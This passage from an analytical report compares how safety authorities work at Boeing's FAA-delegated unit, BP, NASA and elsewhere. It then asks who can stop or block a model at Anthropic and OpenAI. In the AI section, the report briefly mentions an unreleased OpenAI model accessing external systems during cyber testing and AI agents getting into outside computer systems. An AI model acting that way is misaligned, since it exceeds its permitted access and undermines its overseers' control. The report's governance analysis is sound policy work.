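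In August 2020 the FAA made more specific allegations, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes Fine of $1.25M on Boeing for Pressuring Workers* (2020). The FAA accused Boeing managers of harassing people to make them inspect aircraft faster and of threatening to replace them. It also alleged that Boeing refused to interview a "highly qualified" manager in the unit for a promotion after the manager reported undue pressure. HSToday reported that Boeing paid $1.21 million to settle two cases about undue pressure and the structure of the unit. A settlement doesn't prove the allegations, but they fit what members had described in the survey.

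### The reforms of 2020

Congress responded to the crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. The act requires the FAA to approve individual unit members, bans interference with their work, and protects their direct contact with FAA staff. It also allows larger fines for manufacturers that put undue pressure on members, Fierce Electronics reported in *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

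FAA approval restores part of the old system, in which the agency chose its own representatives. It should keep out people who are plainly unqualified or too close to a project. But Boeing still proposes the candidates, and a small FAA office can't know hundreds of them well.

Direct contact with the FAA addresses the communication failure over MCAS. The member who asked about repeated activation could have called an FAA engineer after Boeing closed the matter. But under the act, members still have to decide whether a concern is serious enough to call about, and some who knew about MCAS apparently thought it wasn't.

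The ban on interference makes pressure on an employee a legal risk for the company as well as a problem for that employee. It works best against open threats, because these leave witnesses and emails. A manager who punishes someone quietly is much harder to catch.

An expert panel that Congress ordered under the same act looked for such problems at Boeing. It reviewed more than 4,000 pages of company documents, carried out seven surveys and held interviews, according to The Air Current. The panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit's management, leaving fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings, which affect who is sent home without pay when work is short, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*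 (2024).

Suppose a unit member refuses to approve a part in June, and an aircraft leaves the factory two weeks late as a result. Nobody threatens her. In December, a manager who remembers the delay ranks 20 engineers and puts her 15th instead of eighth, noting that she could be "more collaborative". She gets a smaller pay rise and is more likely to be laid off in the next downturn. She would find it very hard to prove that this was a punishment, but her colleagues might still conclude that it was. To prevent this, the unit would need to set its members' pay and rankings without input from the managers whose work they check.

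Koenig (2024) reported that the panel also found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior management and its workers, and that employees who checked aircraft doubted they could raise problems without retaliation. The reforms had therefore improved the formal structure more than employees' confidence in it. In September 2024 the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which applied only to Boeing, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

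### The door plug and the 2025 allegation

On 5 January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a plug covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Four key bolts were missing. None of the 171 passengers and six crew was seriously injured.

This was a failure of manufacturing rather than design approval, so it offers little evidence about whether the reforms had made unit members more independent. MPR News (2025) reported that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, blamed lapses in Boeing's manufacturing and safety oversight and ineffective inspections and audits by the FAA.

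In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory, asked the head of the programme to halt production because exhausted workers were bypassing procedures. Pierson later testified that he told the programme head the military would stop in such conditions, and the programme head replied that the military was "not a profit-making organization". Boeing kept increasing production. The House committee found no evidence that the factory's problems contributed to either crash, but his experience shows how hard it was for even a senior manager to stop the production line.

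After the door-plug accident, the FAA grounded the MAX 9 for about two weeks and limited Boeing to producing 38 MAX aircraft a month. The limit was still in force in September 2025, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes to Fine Boeing $3.1M Over Widespread Safety Violations* (2025). Such a cap reduces the incentive to rush, because a factory already at the limit gains little by working faster, but it doesn't remove the pressure to deliver a particular aircraft on time.

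That month the FAA (2025) proposed fines of $3,139,319 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024, and gave Boeing 30 days to respond. Among other things, the FAA alleged that a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, even though the member had already determined that the aircraft didn't meet the standards. The FAA didn't say whether the member signed.

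If the allegation is true, this kind of pressure still occurred three years after Congress banned interference. But the case is somewhat encouraging, because the member reached the right conclusion and the FAA found out about the pressure. A single case can't show whether pressure had become more or less common since 2016. Repeating the 2016 survey with a higher response rate and a question about whether members had changed their decisions would be a better test.

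The proposed fine was tiny for a company of Boeing's size. In 2018, its most profitable year, Boeing earned almost $20 billion in gross profit, or about $2.3 million an hour, so the fine would have equalled roughly an hour and a half of gross profit. The FAA said it had proposed the largest fine the law allowed. A fine this small can embarrass the company, but it gives a manager who is late with a delivery little reason to act differently.

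### Should the FAA take the work back?

The FAA could abolish delegation and have its own staff approve everything, which would remove the manufacturer's influence over the approver. In an internal FAA survey in 2019 and 2020, 43% of respondents thought the agency was delegating work inappropriately, but only a quarter of the staff replied, so the share among all staff could be quite different.

Defenders of delegation can point out that aviation became very safe under it. US airline deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95% in the two decades before the MAX crashes, and US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. Worldwide, 2017 was the safest year on record, with about 50 deaths among 4.1 billion passengers, according to the Senate Commerce Committee.

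This record is weaker evidence for the company-run unit. Many of the aircraft flying in those years were designed before the new system began, and flying also became safer for other reasons, such as better training. The American figures also leave out the deaths in the two MAX crashes because both involved foreign airlines, even though the FAA had certified the aircraft.

FAA employees can also yield to pressure or make mistakes. According to the House committee, senior FAA managers overruled their own specialists on a rudder-cable problem on the MAX and on lightning protection for the Boeing 787. The Senate Commerce Committee found that while the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again, Boeing improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure. After batteries caught fire on two 787s in 2013, the National Transportation Safety Board found that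 the FAA's review had missed a gap in Boeing's safety assessment.

To take back all the approval work it delegates, the FAA would also need hundreds of experienced engineers, many of whom it would have to hire from Boeing. Those engineers would gradually come to know less about the company's newest designs. Until the agency had enough engineers, it would either delay safe aircraft or approve aircraft after a hurried review.

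A better approach is for the FAA to delegate less and choose more carefully what it delegates. An FAA engineer adds little by checking a cabin bracket, but might have asked why MCAS relied on a single sensor. The FAA was already supposed to keep riskier work for itself. It failed to do so with MCAS partly because it delegated the software before Boeing made it more powerful, and the change didn't trigger a return to FAA review. The FAA could require a company to hand back any delegated item as soon as a change makes its failure more dangerous, and let the company's unit approve it again only after FAA engineers have reviewed the new design.

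## Is safety better protected by a separate authority or by line managers?

Safety probably needs both line managers and a separate authority. Line managers have to keep the work safe from hour to hour, because nobody else is there to do it, but the specialists who judge whether a danger is acceptable should answer to someone else. Nancy Leveson and Andrew Hopkins, who have both studied major accidents for many years, argue for this separation, and BP adopted a version of it after the Deepwater Horizon explosion. The objections are serious, though careful design can largely answer them. Nearly all the evidence comes from accidents, so we can't use it to measure how much safer separation makes a company.

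### Why specialists should have their own line

In *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident*, Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld give three principles for organising safety engineers. The engineers need influence over decisions and a direct link to decision-makers. They need independence from project management, though not from engineering. They also need direct communication with most of the organisation.

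An independent safety group is of little use if it has no influence. Before the Columbia accident, NASA put its safety engineers in the quality assurance organisation, which other engineers often regarded as a low-prestige group, and this cut them off from the people designing the shuttle. A 1995 report on shuttle management had dismissed safety concerns as part of a "safety shield conspiracy". Colleagues who think this way can ignore a safety engineer's objections, even if the engineer is free to raise them.

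A safety group can also lose its independence gradually. In 1981 NASA set up a panel to review hazards on the shuttle, with a chair and members from the safety organisations. The shuttle programme asked to send a few people as advisers. Some years later programme staff became members, and then they began to lead the panel. By 2000 the programme office was responsible for the panel, programme staff outnumbered the safety engineers, and a member of the programme staff chaired it, contrary to a NASA-wide rule. The panel now reviewed only unfamiliar problems, so it didn't review the foam. Each step may have seemed reasonable, since a panel benefits from members who know the programme.

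Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld think success makes this erosion more likely. The more accidents safety engineers prevent, the more their colleagues doubt that the engineers are needed. If managers then cut the safety budget, there is usually no accident for some time, so the cut seems harmless. One remedy they suggest is to have someone outside the organisation enforce its safety standards.

Hopkins, a sociologist who has written books about two of BP's accidents, says in an interview with Kerin for *Flixborough 50 Years On* that companies usually have technical staff who understand when a plan is too risky. He says senior executives don't hear them because these staff answer to fairly junior business managers. He would put them in a separate function whose head answers to the chief executive. They would still work inside the business units, but specialists senior to them would judge their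 performance, and they couldn't earn bonuses for production, profit or cutting costs.

Many companies try to compromise by giving a site's safety manager two bosses, the site's leader and a safety executive at headquarters. *How do organizational structures impact operational safety?*, by Monteiro, Hopkins and Frutuoso e Melo, explains why this often fails. Usually only one of the two bosses chooses the safety manager, sets the manager's goals and judges the results, while the other is just kept informed. Organisation charts show a solid line to the first boss and a dotted line to the second, and Hopkins wants the solid line to run to headquarters.

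In 2016 and 2017 the researchers studied an oil and gas company whose safety managers reported primarily to their local unit. Its human resources managers reported primarily to headquarters, so the company could centralise a function when it chose to.

Two of its production facilities each had a safety system with one spare pump, and each lost a pump to repairs. The first facility needed one pump and the second needed two, so both had just enough left. Staff at the first treated the loss as a change in risk, analysed it and paid for a temporary backup. Staff at the second filled in a form, decided that nothing had changed and carried on for almost two months, until the regulator shut the facility down.

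Assuming each pump had an independent 2% chance of failing when needed, the chance that the second facility's system would fall short had risen from about 0.1% to about 4%. The staff asked whether the situation counted as a "change" under company procedures, when they should have asked whether the danger had increased. Monteiro and colleagues argue that a specialist from headquarters would have known which question to ask.

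That is plausible, but the first facility asked the right question under the same company structure. The comparison therefore shows that local control produced inconsistent decisions, but it doesn't show that central control would have produced better ones. The researchers also chose this company because its safety function was highly decentralised, and they didn't study a centralised company for comparison.

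### BP's central safety function

Hopkins's *Why 'safety cultures' don't work* explains that before 2010, BP's safety experts had little power and answered to commercial managers. In September 2010, five months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, BP announced a new Safety & Operational Risk (S&OR) function.

Oil & Gas Journal's *BP sets up safety division, restructures upstream* reported that the new division, S&OR, would place its own experts in BP's operating units, audit the units against common standards and have authority to intervene in all aspects of the company's technical activities. Its head, Mark Bly, had led BP's own investigation of the Deepwater Horizon explosion and reported directly to the chief executive, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2011). BP said in its sustainability review for 2010 that the function was independent of the businesses and had a seat on the most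 senior executive team. BP's annual report referred to "defined intervention rights", which suggests limits on when the experts could intervene.

BP had already tried a weaker version. It appointed a safety chief after an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, according to Claims Journal's *BP to Restructure, Create New Safety Unit* (2010). A spokesman said Bly's role would be stronger because he would have representatives in each business unit who could intervene. This matters because a safety chief at headquarters may not hear about a doubtful pressure test until the crew has moved on.

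Hopkins told Kerin that the new design significantly improved process safety (the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions), but he had recommended this kind of design, so he isn't a neutral judge. BP stated in its 2019 sustainability report that its more serious leaks had fallen by 32% over five years, excluding recently acquired sites. With those sites included, the total rose in 2019. Excluding them gives a fairer comparison, but the five years began well after S&OR started work, so the figure is weak evidence of the effect of creating it. After the explosion, BP also put all its drilling under one central team and linked pay more closely to safety, and either change could have reduced leaks.

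In February 2016, BP (2016) announced that a new deputy chief executive, Lamar McKay, would be responsible for safety and operational risk as well as strategy, technology and corporate governance. McKay had run the exploration and production business until then and knew the hazards well, but S&OR now shared its senior executive with several other departments.

In 2020 BP reorganised into 11 teams. According to Natural Gas World's *BP Restructures for Net-Zero Carbon Future*, the new operating division was to focus on "driving safety, efficiency and value growth", goals that can conflict. Rigzone's *BP CEO Shakes Up Structure* reported in June 2026 that the company was undoing that reorganisation from 1 July, partly to make decisions faster.

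None of this proves that BP's safety experts lost their power to intervene. But Hopkins himself thinks companies tend to return to their old ways as memories fade and people leave. BP's executives created S&OR by reorganising the company, and later executives can reorganise it again.

### Objections to separation

Many safety professionals prefer to leave safety with line managers. *Improving safety culture*, a practical guide, describes managers who handle safety every day in their own areas, while the safety specialist acts as a "high-level internal consultant" and no longer as a policeman. A manager who needs somebody else's approval may focus on getting it instead of on whether the work is safe.

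NASA's *Safety Lessons Learned* (2013) offers one answer by defining accountability as responsibility times authority times capability. None of the three is ever zero, so everyone has some accountability. But the formula also supports the objection that a separate authority weakens managers' accountability, since halving a manager's authority halves their accountability.

BP chose a better arrangement, which its 2010 annual report described. According to PropertyCasualty360, the business line stayed accountable for delivery, and the Safety and Operational Risk function (S&OR) had the authority to intervene. Managers still have to decide that the work is safe, and they lose only the power to continue when the specialists object. A company can reinforce this by making managers write their own safety case before the specialists see it, so that they can't claim after an accident that safety was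 another department's job.

Another objection is that outsiders don't know enough about how the work is currently done. Equipment changes, crews find ways around problems, and an engineer at headquarters may be working from last year's drawings. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld's second principle partly allows for this by separating safety staff from project managers but not from engineers. In the second part of their study, Monteiro and colleagues (2020) propose placing safety experts at each site who report to senior specialists elsewhere, an arrangement BP used.

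This solves much of the knowledge problem but brings back some of the original conflict. An expert who works beside the same crew for five years may come to share its view of what is normal, as some banks' risk managers did. The company could move experts between sites, but each new arrival would need time to learn the equipment. It could instead leave them in place and have someone from another site review a sample of their decisions, which would probably preserve more of their knowledge.

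A third objection is that several reviewers may be less careful than one. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that adding guards could make nuclear facilities less secure.

- A single fault can defeat every layer of protection at once, which engineers call common-mode error.
- Each guard may leave the hard work to the others, which Sagan called social shirking.
- People may take bigger risks because they feel protected, which he called overcompensation.

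If one reviewer misses 10% of serious faults, two equally good reviewers working independently would together miss only 1%. But if each relaxes because the other is there and misses 35%, together they would miss about 12%, which is more than the single reviewer missed. Two reviewers become worse than one when each misses more than about 32%. If both hold the same mistaken belief, as the reviewers at Davis-Besse may have done about boric acid, the second adds almost nothing.

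Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* tests Sagan's three reasons in a computer simulation and finds support for two of them. A simulation shows what follows from its assumptions, so this is evidence that the argument is coherent, not that real guards behave this way.

The company in Monteiro and colleagues' study had two groups of safety experts. Staff at its sites who disliked one group's advice would ask the other, which gave them another chance to get the answer they wanted. The experts had to meet informally to keep their answers consistent.

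Sagan's argument is a good reason to have fewer layers of review, but not to give the remaining review to line managers. A company could make one specialist responsible for each decision, and add a second only if the second looks at different evidence, such as the raw test data instead of the summary. It could also require anyone who seeks a second opinion to disclose the first.

Finally, safety staff may produce documents that don't make anyone safer, which Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld call "cosmetic system safety". For example, a team may keep a meticulous hazard log in which every entry justifies a decision the project managers had already made. A separate department may be especially prone to this, since its staff can write reports about a valve but can't redesign it themselves.

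But line managers produce empty paperwork too. Operating staff produced the form that let the second facility run without its spare pump, and no headquarters safety expert took part in the decision. Whether a document can change a decision matters more than who keeps it. A hazard log that hasn't delayed or altered anything in ten years is probably a waste of time.

Hopkins suggests giving safety staff more useful events to count. Air traffic controllers record every case in which two aircraft come closer than the rules allow, even if they are still far apart. Drilling companies could similarly track "kicks", moments when a crew temporarily loses control of a well, and how long the crew takes to notice. A month before the explosion, the crew at Macondo took about 30 minutes to recognise a kick, which Hopkins considers far too long. That number gives a safety specialist a much better argument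 in a meeting than a completed form does.

### The seven arrangements compared

The table applies the eight questions from the opening section to one version of each arrangement. Other countries and companies have different versions.

| | Stop-work authority (US offshore) | Nuclear committee (Britain) | NASA technical authority | Qualified Person (EU) | Bank risk officer (EU) | Accountable executive (US aviation) | Boeing's FAA unit (before 2020 act) |
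|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the power? | Danger of death, serious injury or major environmental harm | Matters in its terms of reference | Waiver requests and flight reviews | Every batch | Material risk decisions | Hazards that reach the executive | Approval tasks the FAA delegates |
| What can the holder block? | One task | Nothing | An exception to a technical standard | One batch | Nothing expressly | Any operation | Approval of a delegated item |
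| Who can override? | The manager with ultimate work authority, by restarting | The operator, which must notify the regulator | Higher management, up to the Administrator | Nobody in the company | No express veto to override | The executive has final authority | The FAA |
| Who decides on restart? | The same manager | The operator | Higher management, if the dispute continues | A Qualified Person, perhaps a different one | The bank's management | The executive | The unit or the FAA |
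| Who appoints and removes? | All workers have the power | Operator appoints; regulator can remove | NASA, by delegation from the Administrator | Manufacturer, which must report unexpected replacements | Bank; supervisory directors must approve removal | The company | Boeing, with little FAA involvement |
| Who pays? | The employer, often a contractor | Operator; independent members get only a fee | NASA, outside the programme | The manufacturer | The bank | The company | Boeing |
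| What does the holder see? | Conditions at the worksite | The operator's submissions | Data partly from staff the project pays | Batch records and test results | The bank's own risk measurements | Reports from managers | Boeing's designs and tests |
| What law stands behind it? | Federal regulation | Site licence | NASA's own rules | EU directive and national law | EU directive and national law | Federal regulation | Federal law on delegation |

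Safety authority seems strongest where work can't proceed without the holder's signature and a refusal has minor consequences, as when a Qualified Person declines to certify a single batch of medicine. Refusing was also easier when people had an alternative, as the water utility's crews and NASA's Starliner managers did.

It also helps if someone outside the line of command learns of a dispute. The British rule on rejected nuclear advice requires this, and it apparently happened before the FAA's 2025 allegation against Boeing.

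The failures fall into two broad groups. On the Deepwater Horizon, at Davis-Besse and in the valsartan case, the people with the power to object didn't recognise the danger. Before the Columbia accident and during the certification of the 737 MAX, some people had doubts. But the organisation under review controlled the money or careers of the people checking it, work continued unless someone objected forcefully, and nobody had to take an unresolved concern to an outsider. Credit Suisse falls in between, because its staff saw the warning but didn't treat it as urgent.

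No single feature separates the successes from the failures. Manufacturers pay their Qualified Persons, as Boeing paid its unit members, but can't overrule them. NASA's chief engineer had funding from outside the shuttle programme in 2006, and the Administrator overruled him anyway. Strength in one area may therefore compensate for weakness in another. The case for counting the Qualified Person as a success rests mostly on the role's legal design, since the register doesn't record how often Qualified Persons refuse to certify a batch.

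### What accident cases can't measure

These are selected cases, and many are well known only because of an accident. They can suggest how a safety authority fails but can't measure how much any feature helps.

To learn from accidents whether reporting lines affect safety, we also need to know how companies without accidents are organised. Suppose safety staff answered to line managers in eight of ten major accidents. If 80% of all companies in the industry are organised that way, we would expect the same result even if reporting lines made no difference. Accident investigations don't cover the companies that had no accident. The two studies of bank risk officers come closest to providing this comparison because they included banks that survived, but banks choose their own reporting lines, so other differences between the banks could explain the results.

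Companies also tend to create safety authorities just after their worst year. If a company averages two serious leaks a year and reorganises after a year with six, it will probably have fewer leaks the next year even if the new structure has no effect. The same caution applies to BP's record.

The experts' conclusions are also not independent of one another. In *NASA Revisited*, Vaughan describes how her book on the Challenger accident led the Columbia board to invite her onto its staff, where she wrote a chapter of its report. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld rely heavily on that report, as do Monteiro and colleagues, who include Hopkins. They may all be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had started from different accidents.

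Better evidence is scarce. The Campbell Institute's *Considerations for Designing an Optimal EHS Organizational Structure* (2024) notes that researchers have studied how best to structure safety departments less than they have studied other influences on safety, such as leadership and culture. A company with 40 similar sites could test this by randomly choosing half of them to have their safety managers report to headquarters, while the rest keep reporting to the site leader. Major accidents are too rare to compare over a few years, but the company could compare how quickly each group of sites noticed a loss of control and how often a safety manager's objection changed a plan.

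## Who can stop or block a model at AI companies today?

Anthropic and OpenAI each have somebody who could hold back a model on safety grounds. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together approve decisions to develop or deploy a model, but the company's policy doesn't protect the officer from a chief executive who disagrees. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, an internal advisory group makes recommendations but executives decide, and a committee of directors can delay a release. Few other developers had put even this much in writing by the end of 2025.

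### What twelve companies had promised

Many frontier AI developers publish a safety framework, a set of rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards and who decides. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. It gives each company a percentage on each criterion and supports each score with quotations and reasons.

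The twelve companies' median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% each for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors. Most frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto.

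A score of 0% means that a company hadn't made a written commitment, but it might still have had a powerful risk executive whom its framework didn't mention. A company could also have scored well with commitments that were weak or that it didn't keep, because the researchers checked only whether commitments existed. The scores involve judgement too, and one of the researchers, Siméon Campos, was the lead author of the proposal that supplied the benchmark. A company that controlled risk well by some other method could have scored badly.

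Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The companies differed most on governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. A company that copied the best governance commitment on every criterion would have scored 75%, while the median company scored 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is because companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas methods of analysing AI risk are still being developed. If so, many companies could improve their governance without waiting for new research.

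Some of these scores are now out of date because Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026 and OpenAI has since published a second framework alongside its first. Anthropic's new version keeps its risk officer, but OpenAI's second framework doesn't create one. Since only four companies scored above zero, at least two more would have to add such a role before the median changed. The finding on internal audit probably still holds too. Anthropic promises internal reviews and a third-party check, roughly once a year, of whether it followed its own procedures. OpenAI promises to assess its new framework at least once a year. Neither document sets up an internal audit department that reports to the board, as recommended in the three lines model.

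### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July puts the Responsible Scaling Officer in charge of carrying out the policy. The officer approves "relevant" decisions to develop or deploy models, checks major contracts against the policy and rules on what the policy means. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The company's experts draft the report, and the chief executive and the officer make the "ultimate determination" on whether its assessment is adequate and on any plans that depend on it.

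This is more than a right to advise, but the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement. Suppose the chief executive wants to release a model that the officer thinks is too dangerous. If both must approve the release, the officer has a veto. But the officer works for a company that the chief executive runs, and the policy doesn't specify who can appoint or dismiss the officer or set their pay.

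The board might never learn that the chief executive and the officer disagreed. After approving a Risk Report, they must promptly send it to the board with their decisions and the internal feedback, but the policy doesn't require them to report that one of them at first refused. European medicines law has a similar gap, which lets a Qualified Person's refusal go unreported.

Anthropic's employees can report a possible breach of the policy anonymously, and they can choose a recipient who doesn't answer to the officer. The company promises to protect them from retaliation, and must notify the board promptly if it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk. Reporting would help if the chief executive released a model without the officer's approval, but it would do little if the officer approved the release under pressure, because the release would then comply with the policy.

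The officer also has few fixed limits to enforce. Before February 2026, Anthropic was committed to reducing its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It dropped that commitment, arguing that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It now commits to delaying only models that could fully automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. Even then, the commitment applies only if Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors, or if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match.

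Anthropic (2026) has clarified that it can still pause development whenever it thinks this is appropriate. The officer can therefore refuse a model in other situations too, but usually has to defend a personal judgement, whereas a Qualified Person who rejects a batch of tablets can often point to a failed test.

### Anthropic's trust and its stock-market prospectus

Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security. Anthropic says the trust is designed to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. The trustees influence decisions about models mostly indirectly, by electing and removing directors.

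The board and the trust have a direct say in one type of decision. Anthropic might justify going ahead with a model by arguing that it adds little danger because other companies' models already create much of the same risk. If this argument plays a major role, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. A veto is sensible here, since a company under commercial pressure will find the argument attractive. But someone has to decide whether the argument played a "major" role, and the only people the policy names who could do so before the report reaches the board are the chief executive and the officer.

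The board also only has to consult the trust before amending the policy. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, which shows how easily the rules can change. These changes don't necessarily weaken the rules. The April revision, for example, let the trust demand an external review of a Risk Report and approve the company's choice of reviewers.

Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing states that the trust will be able to elect and remove a majority of the directors, but that a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, one of the co-founders. It would have to act through the directors it elects.

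The trust's majority may also be less secure than it sounds. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes a seven-member board on which the trust elects three directors and other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, who could break a tie, but it can't appoint or remove that director without the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control. On this account, the trust can be sure of only three of the seven votes in a dispute with the founders.

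It may be possible to bypass the trust. Fortune (June 2026) described a "kill switch" that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could use. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concluded from the later prospectus that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

The founders' control can help safety because they can outvote outside shareholders who might press the company to release a model early. The company also warns investors in its prospectus that its public-benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities, so shareholders would find it harder to claim that a costly delay had surprised them. But if the founders want to release a model that the officer considers unsafe, their control makes them harder for the officer to resist.

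### OpenAI's advisers and directors

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group drawn from the company's leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs, and "OpenAI Leadership" can approve or reject the recommendation. The framework formally limits these executives by committing OpenAI not to deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. But by rejecting the group's advice, the executives can also overrule its judgment of what is sufficient.

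The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, has more power. OpenAI (2025) said in February 2025 that the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. Сизов (2026), in a Ukrainian news report that draws on TechCrunch, writes that the committee makes the final decision on whether OpenAI releases new models.

A power to delay helps only if the directors learn of a problem in time, while a required approval works like a nuclear hold point. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European requirements, doesn't settle which of these the committee has. It mentions the committee only as a body that receives material updates to the framework "for oversight".

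The table applies the report's eight questions to the two companies' arrangements. For OpenAI, "not in the framework" means not in the *Frontier Governance Framework*. That document refers readers to an appendix of the *Preparedness Framework* for more detail on deployment decisions.

| | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee |
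|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the power? | Risk Reports and "relevant" model decisions | Deployment of frontier capabilities | Major model releases |
| What can the holder block? | Development or deployment, by refusing approval | Nothing | A release, at least temporarily |
| Who can override? | No rule for a disagreement with the chief executive | OpenAI's leadership | Not in the framework |
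| Who decides on restart? | No separate rule | OpenAI's leadership | Not in the framework |
| Who appoints and removes? | Not in the policy | Not in the framework | Not in the framework |
| Who sets pay and budget? | Pay not in the policy; the officer oversees resources for carrying it out | Not in the framework | Not in the framework |
| What does the holder see? | Risk Reports, feedback on them and staff complaints | Test results and outside experts' opinions | Major releases and material changes to the framework |
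| What law stands behind it? | A voluntary policy, with legal duties handled in separate documents | A framework written partly to comply with the law | The same, plus agreements with two state attorneys general |

Under those agreements, the commercial company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when they make safety and security decisions, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). This is one way to separate safety decisions from cost and schedule without appointing a separate decision-maker, though outsiders can't easily tell what a director considered.

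In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one kind and began preparing another version of its *Preparedness Framework* after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### Who held back GPT-6.1 Astra?

In the last week of September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as planned. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reported that the model had performed poorly in safety evaluations. It attributed the decision only to OpenAI, without naming a person or group within the company.

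Under the company's published rules, this could have happened in several ways. The Safety Advisory Group could have recommended against release and persuaded the executives. The executives could have decided against release before the group gave its advice. Or the Safety and Security Committee could have stopped executives who wanted to go ahead.

Only the last possibility would show that OpenAI has a safety authority that can block a release management wants. In the other two, management restrained itself. That is welcome, but management might decide differently when a competitor is ahead or the test results are less clear. For shuttle flight STS-121, by contrast, the public knew which two NASA officials had voted "no go" and who had overruled them, so outsiders could judge how the system had worked.

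The circumstances also made this refusal easier than some others would be. OpenAI had started to roll out an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, at the beginning of the month, so it still had a new product to sell. NASA similarly had another spacecraft to use when it brought Starliner home empty. OpenAI's safety procedures were also already under scrutiny after several incidents in which its AI agents had got into outside computer systems, so another bad release would have been especially embarrassing.

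### Paul Christiano joins the committee

Earlier in September, OpenAI added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and outspoken critic of the industry, to its Safety and Security Committee. Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he helped develop a widely used method of training language models with human feedback. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies whether AI models could threaten the people who build them.

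In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned of a meaningful risk that rapid progress would lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He added that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular.

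Christiano's appointment addresses a weakness many banks had before 2008, when the directors who oversaw risk often had no experience of finance. He can read a technical report on a model's behaviour and ask what the testers left out. He is also unlikely to share the executives' appetite for risk. In the Davis-Besse and valsartan cases, the people with the power to object didn't recognise the danger, and someone as suspicious and as knowledgeable about the field could have been more useful than a stronger veto.

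But he is one member of a committee, and he can object only to what he hears about. He will also attend board meetings of OpenAI's commercial arm as a non-voting observer, which should help him learn about planned releases in advance (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). He does vote on the nonprofit's board and its safety committee, so his influence over a particular model depends on whether the committee must approve each release or has to step in to stop it.

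Outsiders may find it hard to tell how much difference Christiano makes. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, had not commented publicly on the recent safety incidents by 11 September, Сизов reported, and OpenAI didn't reply when TechCrunch asked for Kolter's views. Christiano thinks the world should judge OpenAI and other developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee could help make that possible by publishing how often it has delayed a release and whether the executives agreed.

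## Which of these powers would work inside an AI developer?

Two of these powers should work well inside an AI developer. One lets staff stop a training run, which wastes fairly little work because software can save the run's progress. The other requires a separate official to agree before anyone departs from a written safety rule, such as a ban on internet access during training. Certifying a model for release is the hardest power to copy because there is no agreed definition of a safe model yet. Committees, risk officers and accountable executives could also help, but they would need more protection from commercial pressure than AI developers have usually given them.

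### Stopping a training run

The water utility's crews stopped readily because another crew could finish the job. Engineers can likewise save a copy of a model during training, pause the run and resume it later. If a three-month run uses computers that cost $2 million a day, a six-hour pause to investigate a strange result would cost $500,000, or about 0.3% of the total.

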